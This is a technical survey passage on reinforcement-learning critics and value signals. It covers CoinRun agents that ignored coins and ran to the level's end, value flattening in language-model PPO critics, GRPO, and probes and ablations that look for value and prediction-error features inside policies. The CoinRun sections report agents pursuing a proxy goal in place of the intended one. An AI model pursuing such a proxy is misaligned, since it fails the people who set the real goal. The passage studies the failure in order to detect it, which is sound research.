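PPO performed better when the policy and critic were separated, so that value prediction no longer trained the policy's features. PPG also outperformed shared PPO, even though it used value prediction to update the policy's features four times as often in these experiments. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of PPG's pooled batches. When they varied the batch size, performance and the amount of information about value in the policy's features rose only with large, diverse batches. The increase in information about which level the agent was in came mainly from the additional updates. Learning to predict value seems to help a policy when what is learned applies across levels, but to encourage memorization when it applies to only one.

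PPG with separate networks also gives an analyst a second value estimate, computed from the policy's features. This estimate is evidence of what those features can predict, but the policy may not use that information to select actions.

### Different proxies in one CoinRun agent

The policy and critic can learn different things even when they share features. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level used one convolutional network with separate outputs for actions and value. Langosco and colleagues tested the two outputs separately.

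Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

They then put the agent in levels where it could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. If the policy had learned to go to the place the critic valued most, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

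These two tests are the evidence that the critic valued a location while the policy had learned a direction.

### How a critic can train a policy that disagrees with it

The critic affects the policy only during training, through advantages for actions in states the agent visited. Several rules for behaviour may fit those advantages equally well.

In a corridor of three squares with a wall to the right of square 3, moving right from square 3 collects a coin worth 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the true values of the squares for an agent that always moves right are 8.1, 9 and 10. If the critic is accurate, moving right gives a prediction error of 0 in every square, while moving left from square 2 gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. Training therefore discourages moving left, but the agent could avoid moving left equally well by learning "go right" or "go to the wall".

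Suppose we remove the coin and let the agent walk through the wall to a fourth square. The critic was never trained on this square and might give it a value of 5. Moving there from square 3 would then produce an error of 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5. An error like that would discourage the move during training, but the policy is fixed during a test, so the agent still moves right.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some solutions over others that fit the same data equally well. The policy and critic have different tasks, which may explain why they favour different shortcuts. A policy can do well in CoinRun by moving right almost all the time and jumping over obstacles. A critic can't predict well with a constant output because its target changes along the level, and the end wall is a reliable sign that the reward is near.

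The policy update is also too noisy to follow the critic's estimates exactly. Ilyas and colleagues compared updates computed from about 2,000 steps with one computed from ten million. The directions often matched poorly, and were sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

### Later tests of the CoinRun result

A different team reproduced the policy's behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

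*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the failure, also describes training an agent that misgeneralized in this way. It reports that a method called ACE produced an agent with the correct goal after the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information.

The original experiment also tested the CoinRun agent in which Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature. When the coin was elsewhere in the level, the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. A feature that detects coins in normal levels is therefore not enough to make an agent pursue them.

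These later results are about the policy. The evidence that the critic assigned higher value to the wall comes from the original team. Their 114 crossings are much weaker evidence about PPO in general than about the agents they tested.

### Testing the policy directly

In situations like those in training, a critic that agrees with Monte Carlo values is good evidence of how much reward the policy collects. The critic's errors can also help explain how training shaped the policy, since they affected the advantages used to update it. But the critic is weak evidence of what the policy will do when the true goal and a proxy require different actions. To find that out, the analyst has to create such a situation and watch what the policy does.

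*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) evaluates agents on "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing a proxy goal does not achieve the true goal, and on ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same behaviour. On 256 distinguishing levels, the researchers measured both the true return and the return the agent would have earned if the proxy were the goal. They never used this proxy return for training.

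The ordinary levels and the proxy return are needed because a low true return has several possible causes.

| Ordinary levels | True return when the goals differ | Proxy return when the goals differ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The policy pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The policy pursues the proxy |
| High | Low | Low | The policy pursues a different proxy or cannot cope with the new levels |
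| Low | Low | Low | The policy did not learn the task |

The analyst should also allow for accidental success, because an agent running through a CoinRun level will sometimes hit a coin it is not looking for. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by treating the coin as invisible. The agent trained with the coin always at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced the policy somewhat.

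A check of this kind can distinguish only the goals it was designed to separate. Telling "go right" from "go to the wall" therefore required making the wall permeable as well as moving the coin. The critic's high estimates at the wall were useful because they suggested a second proxy to test, even though the policy turned out not to pursue it.

These checks are still needed when a critic passes every test. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

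## Why critics in language-model training are hard to read

The CoinRun critic assigned value to the wrong thing, but its estimates rose and fell as the agent moved, so researchers could work out what drove them. A language model's critic often gives nearly the same estimate throughout a response, even when the chance of a correct answer changes sharply. Researchers discovered this by restarting the model from points inside a response, averaging the rewards of many continuations, and comparing those averages with the critic's estimates.

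### An early check on critics

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for PPO critics trained on maths problems. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B. A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the true value of a partial solution was the probability that the model would go on to answer correctly. At each reasoning step, the researchers sampled 256 continuations and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the continuations' average reward.

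The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%. Even a perfect critic would have scored below 100%, because an average of 256 continuations is off by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time when the true value is 0.5. But many of the critic's errors were far larger than this sampling error. It often gave high estimates to steps with almost no chance of success and low estimates to steps that nearly always succeeded.

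The researchers also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest estimate. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training. The researchers could consistently identify the best step by averaging just nine continuations.

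A standard check on the critic, explained variance, had missed the problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1. These critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but a critic can score that well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose two steps in an easy problem have true values of 0.7 and 1, and two in a hard problem have true values of 0 and 0.3. A critic that outputs 0.85 for both easy steps and 0.15 for both hard ones has an explained variance of 0.84, yet it doesn't distinguish the better step from the worse one in either problem.

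Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages over nine continuations and kept the rest of PPO the same. Training then reached PPO's best accuracy on competition maths 1.5 times as fast for the 7B model and 3 times as fast for a smaller one. The critic's poor estimates had apparently been slowing the policy's training.

### Value flattening

In September 2026, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* named the problem value flattening and proposed a cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. They measured the true value at 5% intervals through each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point.

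The Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates hardly moved and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The researchers chose example responses that had large jumps, so the examples exaggerate how often values change. But a plot of the changes between neighbouring points showed the same mismatch, as the Monte Carlo changes were widely spread and the critic's changes clustered near zero.

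Over training, the critic's average estimate for a response became better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones. A shrinking share of the variation in its estimates also came from differences within responses. This fits the earlier result that critics could have high explained variance and still fail to rank steps.

The researchers found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the maze, the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate. But they kept the training settings fixed, so the critic had to learn the values of more squares from the same training, which may explain some of the smoothing.

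### How one final reward favours level estimates

These experiments used γ = λ = 1 and no penalty for drift, so every token in a response had the same training target, the final reward R. Let vₜ be the critic's estimate at token t and v̄ the average of its estimates over all T tokens. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the response gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is 0 because deviations from an average sum to 0. This leaves

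average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the critic's estimates within the response, so the loss penalizes any variation. The table compares two critics on a three-token response with R = 1.

| Critic | Estimates | (v̄ − R)² | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Level | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

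The level critic has the lower loss on this response, even if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are the true values.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss averaged over all possible responses is still lowest when every estimate equals the true value, so a level critic isn't the best one overall. For example, suppose every response starts with a true value of 0.5 and its first step settles the outcome, so that the value becomes 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic outputs 0.5 and then 1 or 0, for an average loss of (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A critic that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The accurate critic's loss includes a variance penalty of 0.0625, but its total is lower because its average estimate is closer to the reward.

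The variance penalty therefore suppresses variation that the critic can't yet connect to the outcome. For the flattening to persist, something must also make that connection hard to learn.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* suggests that the similarity of neighbouring tokens has this effect. Two neighbouring states in a response differ by a single token, so the critic's internal representations of them are almost identical. If the critic's last layer multiplies a representation h by weights w, so that V = w·h, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

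2(V − R)h

When two states have similar representations and errors of the same sign, their gradients point in nearly the same direction. In measurements, these gradients stayed closely aligned throughout training, though the alignment weakened with distance between tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens thus gives the critic far fewer than 1,000 independent training examples. If every token had the same gradient, each small update would move all the estimates together and could not correct the differences between them.

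### Training the critic on fewer tokens

The researchers address this by training the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still produces an estimate at every token. Compared with ordinary PPO, the method reduced the squared error in the shape of the value curve by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third.

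The critic was trained at those same points, so the figures do not show how much the estimates improved elsewhere. The paper shows lower errors across whole responses for only six example problems. It also compares each critic with Monte Carlo values for its own policy, and the two policies had learned different things.

The policy's average accuracy on seven maths tests also rose, from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on four or eight points worked about as well as training on three, but most of the benefit disappeared with 16 or 64 points.

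Where the points fall also matters. With three randomly placed points, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. This is not surprising if every token is equally likely to be chosen, because random placement then has the same average loss as training on all tokens. The result shows that using fewer tokens isn't enough by itself. Three fixed points also share one target, so the variance penalty still applies. The benefit of fixed points may come mostly from spacing them apart, or from always including a late one.

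### Critics that fall back to the group average

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Hista and Numca* that a critic's nearly level estimates tend to be close to the model's average success rate on the problem. They kept the policy fixed and trained critics on responses it had already written, so lag behind a changing policy can't be the cause. Their first test covered about 5,000 points in responses to about 1,000 maths problems, using 20 continuations from each point as the reference. The table gives the average absolute error for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

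| Estimate | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, on data it had not trained on | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it had trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Average reward of 40 responses to the problem | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The last row uses one number for every token of every response to a problem, and λ does not affect it. The critic did no better than this on new data and only slightly better on data it had already seen. The critic's estimates were usually very close to the group average.

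The reference values are noisy, which makes every method look less accurate than it is. With 20 continuations and a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would have an average error of about 0.09. But noise does not explain why the critic did so little better than the group average. In a second test, on a 3-billion-parameter model and five kinds of task, averaging only two continuations was more accurate than the critic every time.

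The responses contained information that the critic did not use. Chen and colleagues grouped responses to the same problem by the numbers that had appeared in them so far, then averaged the final rewards within each group. On problems with many numbers, these averages had an error of 0.132, compared with 0.159 for the critic, but they did not help with science questions. A more general method, which groups partial responses by the similarity of the model's internal activations, beat the critic on all five kinds of task.

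The effect of a level critic, one that estimates the same value V at every token, depends on λ. Every prediction error is 0 except the last, which is R − V. At λ = 1, every token gets the advantage R − V, just as it would with a single baseline for the whole response and no critic. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of that error. Nearly all the credit then goes to the last few dozen tokens, whether or not they affected the answer.

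### Changes in the wrong direction

A critic's estimates might be nearly flat but still rise slightly after a good step and fall slightly after a bad one. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026, using five checkpoints from PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems and ran 128 continuations from nine points in every response. They then checked whether the critic's estimate and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

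The two agreed 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 for one case, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992 across this mistake, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Agreement below 50% does not necessarily mean the critic had learned to rate good steps as bad. If its estimate rose slowly throughout every response, it would agree with every rise in the true value and disagree with every fall, so its score would equal the share of changes that were rises. The measure also gives a tiny change the same weight as a fall of 0.992.

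The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, tracking-value PPO or TPPO, makes the critic predict changes instead of a separate value at each token. It relies on Bayes' rule. If a response's odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, then each new token changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the token in responses that succeed ÷ its probability in responses that fail)

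If the value is 0.5, the odds of success are 1. Among responses that share the same text so far, a next token that is three times as likely in successful responses as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, keeps a running total and converts the total into a probability. Each number affects every later estimate, so the final reward trains that number through all of those estimates. This training doesn't guarantee that the numbers match the logarithms of the true ratios.

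With the policy held fixed, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. When the researchers kept only changes larger than one standard error, the figures rose to 53.9% and 51.1%. Even then, an analyst couldn't rely on the critic to show which step in a response went wrong.

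The trained policy improved much more than this. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9% with TPPO. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's advantages also had the same sign as advantages computed from Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did.

That last result is weak evidence of better tracking. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, which is positive for every correct response and negative for every incorrect one as long as V stays between 0 and 1. TPPO's formula keeps V in that range, but an ordinary critic can get the sign wrong by predicting an impossible value, such as a 110% chance of success. The score also counts a disagreement whenever all the continuations had the same result as the original response, because the Monte Carlo advantage is then exactly 0. If this happened more often for one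 critic than the other, their scores would differ even if both tracked values equally well.

### Other reasons a critic's estimate can mislead

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues that critics are not an inherent weakness of language-model training. Its recipe limits the critic's estimates to the possible range of rewards and trains the critic on actual returns, among other changes. In tests on maths and rubric-graded tasks, the recipe used one response per prompt and matched or exceeded methods that compare a group of responses. But the experiments on simulated robots showed that a critic can help training even when its estimates are far from the true values.

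One option in this recipe is to give the critic information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer. A critic that sees the correct answer might lower its estimate as soon as the response departs from it. An analyst could not conclude from the drop that the mistake was recognizable from the response alone.

The choice of training data can also change what the critic's estimate means. Some training programs discard responses that hit the length limit before finishing. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that discarding them for both the policy and the critic makes the objective the reward among completed responses, so cut-off responses can become more common. Suppose half of all responses are cut off and receive no reward, while 80% of the rest are correct. The true value is 0.4, but a critic trained only on completed responses would learn to predict 0.8. Zhou and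 colleagues therefore keep the cut-off responses when training the critic.

Some researchers have found that problems with especially variable rewards can dominate the critic's updates, and they give these problems less weight. Before comparing a critic's estimates across problems, an analyst should check which responses the critic was trained on and how the loss weighted them.

### Training without a critic

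Many developers avoid these problems by not training a critic. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free methods such as GRPO as the default for language models, partly because they save memory.

GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward of a group of responses. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each token in a correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.77.

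The group mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at the end of the prompt. It is noisy (with eight responses, its standard error here is 0.17), but it doesn't have a critic's learned biases. The mean also includes the reward of the response being scored, which biases the policy update slightly. A related method, RLOO, avoids this by averaging only the other responses.

An analyst can use logged group means to see which problems are hard for the model and how its success rate changes during training, but not to see where in a response the chance of success changed. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets the same positive advantage as the correction. Likewise, a page of sound reasoning followed by one fatal error gets the same negative advantage as the error.

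With a group mean, an analyst also cannot edit one line of a response and see how the value estimate changes. The mean is an average of past rewards, so testing even an edited prompt requires sampling a new group of responses.

Monte Carlo values can still be estimated within a response, but they measure the policy's results rather than a learned expectation, and they take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 5.9 million continuations to check roughly 5,000 responses. One can also look for a value estimate in the policy's own activations, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* does to obtain a baseline for training.

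### What a level critic curve means

When a critic's estimates stay level through a response, the true value may also be level. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success. At the last PPO checkpoint in the tracking study, the Monte Carlo value did not change in just over half of the intervals between neighbouring points, so a level estimate is right for those stretches of text.

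A level curve therefore doesn't show whether the critic has flattened its values or every step was equally good. To tell the difference, an analyst can sample continuations from before and after a suspicious step. With 64 continuations from each point, a fall in the true value from 0.8 to 0.5 would be nearly four standard errors, which is large enough to detect reliably. If the Monte Carlo value falls and the critic's estimate does not, the critic has missed the change.

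Even when a critic's value curve is flat, its height can be informative. A critic that stays near 0.9 on one problem and 0.2 on another has probably learned that the first is easier, provided its training data and loss don't distort the comparison.

A flat value curve also doesn't show that the policy failed to detect its own mistake. The critic is usually a separate network, and its estimate may not drop after an error that the policy goes on to correct. The policy's activations could therefore contain information about its chance of success that the critic's estimates lack.

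## Looking for value and prediction errors inside the policy network

Developers keep the policy after training and usually discard the critic, and models trained with GRPO never had one. If the policy's activations contained an estimate of future reward, an analyst could read it without a critic. Researchers have looked for such estimates in game-playing agents and in language models, and some report finding prediction errors as well.

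### Why a policy might contain value information

A policy can work without representing value. An agent that always takes the best action only needs to rank the actions. At the edge of the pit, where jumping is worth 8 and walking is worth 0, the agent would behave the same way if jumping were worth 108 and walking were worth 100.

In one idealized setting, the policy's probabilities reveal more than a ranking. Suppose each step earns a bonus of τ times the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then satisfies

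log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

Here V is a "soft" value that counts the bonuses as well as the rewards. With τ = 4, the optimal policy jumps at the pit 88% of the time, and V is about 8.5. If we know τ, we can calculate from the probabilities that jumping is worth 8 more than walking. But action values of 108 and 100 would give the same probabilities, so τ and the probabilities aren't enough to calculate V.

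For a language model, Q = r + γV(s′), so the right-hand side becomes δ/τ. At the soft optimum, a token's log probability would therefore be a scaled prediction error.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, offer the identity as a reason to look for value inside language models, not as proof that it is there. The identity holds only if the policy is exactly optimal for the reward plus the bonus. A language model first learns to imitate text, so it can give a token low probability simply because the word is rare.

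We can also expect value information for less idealized reasons. Predicting text can require judging it, since a solution with a mistake is more likely to continue with a correction. Features that the policy needs for other purposes may also predict reward. For example, Garcin and colleagues trained policies separately from their critics, and the policies' features still contained information about the return. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, can detect such information whether or not the policy uses it.

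### Probes on Pong agents

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe an early search for value. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and mostly studied one agent whose policy and critic were separate networks.

Their main method needed no labels. In Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. The researchers recorded the network's activations for each position from both players' points of view, s₁ and s₂, and trained a probe f to minimize

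(f(s₁) + f(s₂))² + α[(1 − |f(s₁)|)² + (1 − |f(s₂)|)²]

The first term is 0 when the two outputs are opposite. The second term, weighted by α, pushes the outputs towards 1 and −1, so the probe can't succeed by always outputting 0.

With some versions of the second term, the method found value-like directions in late layers of the critic. In the policy network, it found directions that tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. The loss function helps explain why. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's side and −1 otherwise has a loss of 0, while one that correctly outputs 0.2 and −0.2 for a nearly even position has a loss of 1.28α. Changing α doesn't alter which probe has the lower loss, and the researchers found that it didn't help much.

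Supervised probes trained to reproduce the critic's estimates found information about value in the policy network. But Dumas and colleagues did not measure how accurate these probes were. The critic was also a poor source of labels, because it rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent.

Even an accurate supervised probe would not show that the policy represents value, because the probe could learn to calculate value from the ball's position, which any Pong policy needs to encode. One check is to train the same probe on the raw screen and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the policy's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. A reader of the post also suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output falls as expected.

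### How to recognize a prediction error

A prediction error δ is a more specific target than a value estimate because it is the difference between the outcome of a step, r + γV(s′), and the prior expectation, V(s). A signal that encodes δ should rise with the outcome when the expectation is fixed, and fall with the expectation when the outcome is fixed. If an outcome is fully expected, the signal should be the same whether that outcome is good or bad.

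This two-sided test comes from research on dopamine neurons, brain cells that fire more when an experience is better than expected and go quiet when it is worse. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) notes that scientists have questioned this account in recent years, but that a new finding supports it. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean turned the test into formal axioms, and Rutledge and colleagues applied them to brain scans in 2010.

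Both sides need checking because outcomes and errors are strongly correlated. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy problems, which it solves 80% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time. It knows these odds. The table compares the true prediction error with a signal that just equals the reward.

| Problem | Solved? | Share of cases | Expectation | δ | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
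| Easy | Yes | 40% | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Easy | No | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Hard | Yes | 10% | 0.2 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Hard | No | 40% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The reward signal has a correlation of 0.8 with δ, although it does not include expectation. Solved problems distinguish the two, because the true error is 0.2 for an easy problem and 0.8 for a hard one, while the reward signal is 1 for both.

A plain value signal can pass the correlation test in the same way. Steps in the middle of an episode often have no reward, so their outcome is just the new value V(s′), which tends to be high when δ is positive.

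With enough data, an analyst can test how the signal depends on both outcome and expectation by fitting it as a weighted sum of the two. The weights are equal and opposite if the signal is a prediction error, whereas a reward signal has a weight of 0 on expectation.

The effect of expectation can be harder to detect than the effect of the outcome. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a 2002 theory by the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd that more surprising results produce larger brain responses. He and his colleagues told people their odds of winning 10 cents and measured their brain responses with scalp electrodes. They found no sign that the response to a missed reward depended on the odds. Two decades later, a replication showed that the original test had lacked statistical power.

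### Error-like features in Llama 3

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They gave the model small learning tasks as text and kept its weights fixed, so it could learn only from the earlier steps in the prompt. The errors they looked for therefore concern points in a game described in the prompt, not what the model's developers rewarded.

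In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again for points. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven were random. Llama 3 70B scored well above chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored at about chance.

The researchers fitted three simple models to the larger model's choices. Q-learning fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A version that ignored future rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

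They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the end of each of the model's 80 layers, recorded just before each choice. To produce large prediction errors, they included runs in which the points or the effects of the actions changed halfway through. They correlated the autoencoders' features with the prediction errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58.

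To test whether the model used this feature, the researchers set it to 0 before each choice. The model then scored significantly worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the model's behaviour less like Q-learning. Setting the error-like feature to −10 weakened later layers' correlations with values and errors.

In the second task, the model read records of 50 Q-learning agents finding their way across a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The model predicted the same moves less accurately when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones. Removing the rewards did not affect accuracy while the agents were exploring but reduced it later.

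A small effect of this kind can understate how much reward matters. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) makes a similar point about models fitted to human choices. If a model predicts those choices well without using rewards, that does not show that people ignored the rewards. The agents in the grid learned their moves from rewards, so a record of the moves still contains some information about the rewards.

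The researchers removed four features from this task, each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' errors. This significantly reduced prediction accuracy, while removing the least correlated features in the same layers had little effect.

The third task had no reward. The model read random walks on a network of 15 named points in three clusters and predicted the next point. Its activations resembled the successor representation, a table of expected future visits to each point, more than a table of one-step probabilities (the highest correlations were 0.62 and 0.49). Features also matched the errors that train the successor representation much better than they matched a measure of how improbable each step was (0.60 and 0.18). The best possible accuracy was 25%, and removing one feature in layer 64 cut the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

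### What the Llama experiments leave open

Demircan and colleagues tested their features by correlation with δ, without checking outcome and expectation separately. As the earlier example showed, a signal that tracks only the reward can correlate more strongly with δ than the feature in layer 34 did. The researchers plotted that feature beside δ for six runs and found similar jumps after unexpected events, but a reward signal would also jump when the points changed. Once the model had learned the new rule, however, an error signal should fade, while a reward signal should stay at its new level.

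Time could also produce a correlation, because an agent's errors in the grid are large at first and shrink as it learns. A feature that tracks how much of the prompt the model has read might therefore correlate with those errors.

The researchers also had some freedom in defining the error. In the first task, they averaged it over the last four steps, partly because this fitted the model's activations well. In the other two tasks, they used the whole history.

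Removing the features shows that the model used them, but not that it used them as prediction errors. The model needs information about which choices earned points, so removing a plain reward feature should also lower its score. A better control would remove a feature that tracks reward equally well but not expectation, and compare how each removal changes the model's behavior after an unexpected outcome. Another limitation is that the autoencoders are task-specific. Demircan and colleagues leave replication in other models to future work.

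### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a language model's hidden state are enough to predict whether the model will solve a problem. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of that state.

Their value probe is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. At each token, it takes the activations of one layer of the language model and outputs a value estimate. The researchers trained it to reduce the squared prediction errors along each response, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They did not change the language model.

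They ranked the neurons' importance by adding up the absolute weights connecting each one to the probe's hidden layer, then removed those with the smallest totals. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the pruned probe's AUC for predicting a correct answer stayed roughly level even when only 1% of the neurons remained. This held for several models from 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and for maths, science questions, coding and instruction following. At the last token of finished responses to maths problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

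The information could be spread across many neurons even though 1% of them are enough to predict success. For example, if every neuron carried a noisy copy of the question's length, any few dozen might predict success about as well as the full set. Training new probes on random sets of the same size would test this.

It is also unclear how much the probe detects beyond simple properties of the question. The next table gives the average AUC across four models and two benchmarks, again measured before the model wrote anything.

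| Predictor of a correct answer | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all neurons | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 |

Question length alone predicted almost as well as the value neurons, and better than them on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers used the pruning level that gave the best AUC.

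Some of the low scores still contain useful information. On science questions, Phi-3.5-mini's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.29, meaning it was usually more confident about questions it got wrong than about those it got right. Reversing the ranking gives 0.71, higher than the 0.63 for value neurons. A trained probe learns which direction to use from labelled examples, but the confidence measure did not use any.

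A more useful comparison would combine length, topic and stated confidence in one predictor, then measure how much the value neurons improve its predictions. The same caution applies to features at the end of a response. Nagilla and colleagues found that those separating good from bad reasoning mostly indicated whether the model had finished.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model needed these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. They compared this with removing random neurons, neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token, and neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations. The 7-billion-parameter model's original accuracy was 75.2%.

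| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The model depends on something in these neurons, but the next-token column is a reason to doubt that the probe's target explains the damage. The model's only output is a next-token prediction, yet removing the neurons most useful to a next-token probe did no harm. A neuron can therefore be useful to a probe without being necessary to the model, and the value neurons may matter for reasons unrelated to value.

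One candidate is their size. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) study "massive activations", extreme values that appear in a few coordinates on a small number of tokens. Other coordinates are extreme on most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that such coordinates in the last layer help models predict frequent words.

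Setting such a coordinate to zero is a drastic change. If a coordinate normally varies between 49 and 51, it can carry only a small signal about the current problem, but zeroing it moves it by about 50. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons overlap with large-magnitude coordinates. They ran four further controls in layer 2, including massive activations and "rogue dimensions", another class of outlier. Removing the value neurons cut accuracy to 37.0%, while the most damaging control cut it to 65.8%. This is evidence against the simplest version of the size explanation in that layer. They did not report these controls for layer 5, where removing the value neurons cut accuracy to 1.2%.

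Removing a few neurons can have a large effect even when they were not found by searching for value. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified a small set of "keystone" neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which collapsed when they were removed. Removing the same number of random neurons did limited damage, and removing the neurons with the largest weights did not reproduce the collapse. So if a model collapses when certain neurons are removed, but not when random ones are, that is only weak evidence that those neurons encode value.

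A gentler test replaces each activation with its average. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used averages from 200 trials, balanced across outcomes, so that the replacement removed information about the current trial without favouring any outcome. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that zeroing neurons gave more stable results than replacing their activations with averages. Neither method is reliably neutral, so a finding is more convincing if it holds under both.

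### Reasoning and factual recall

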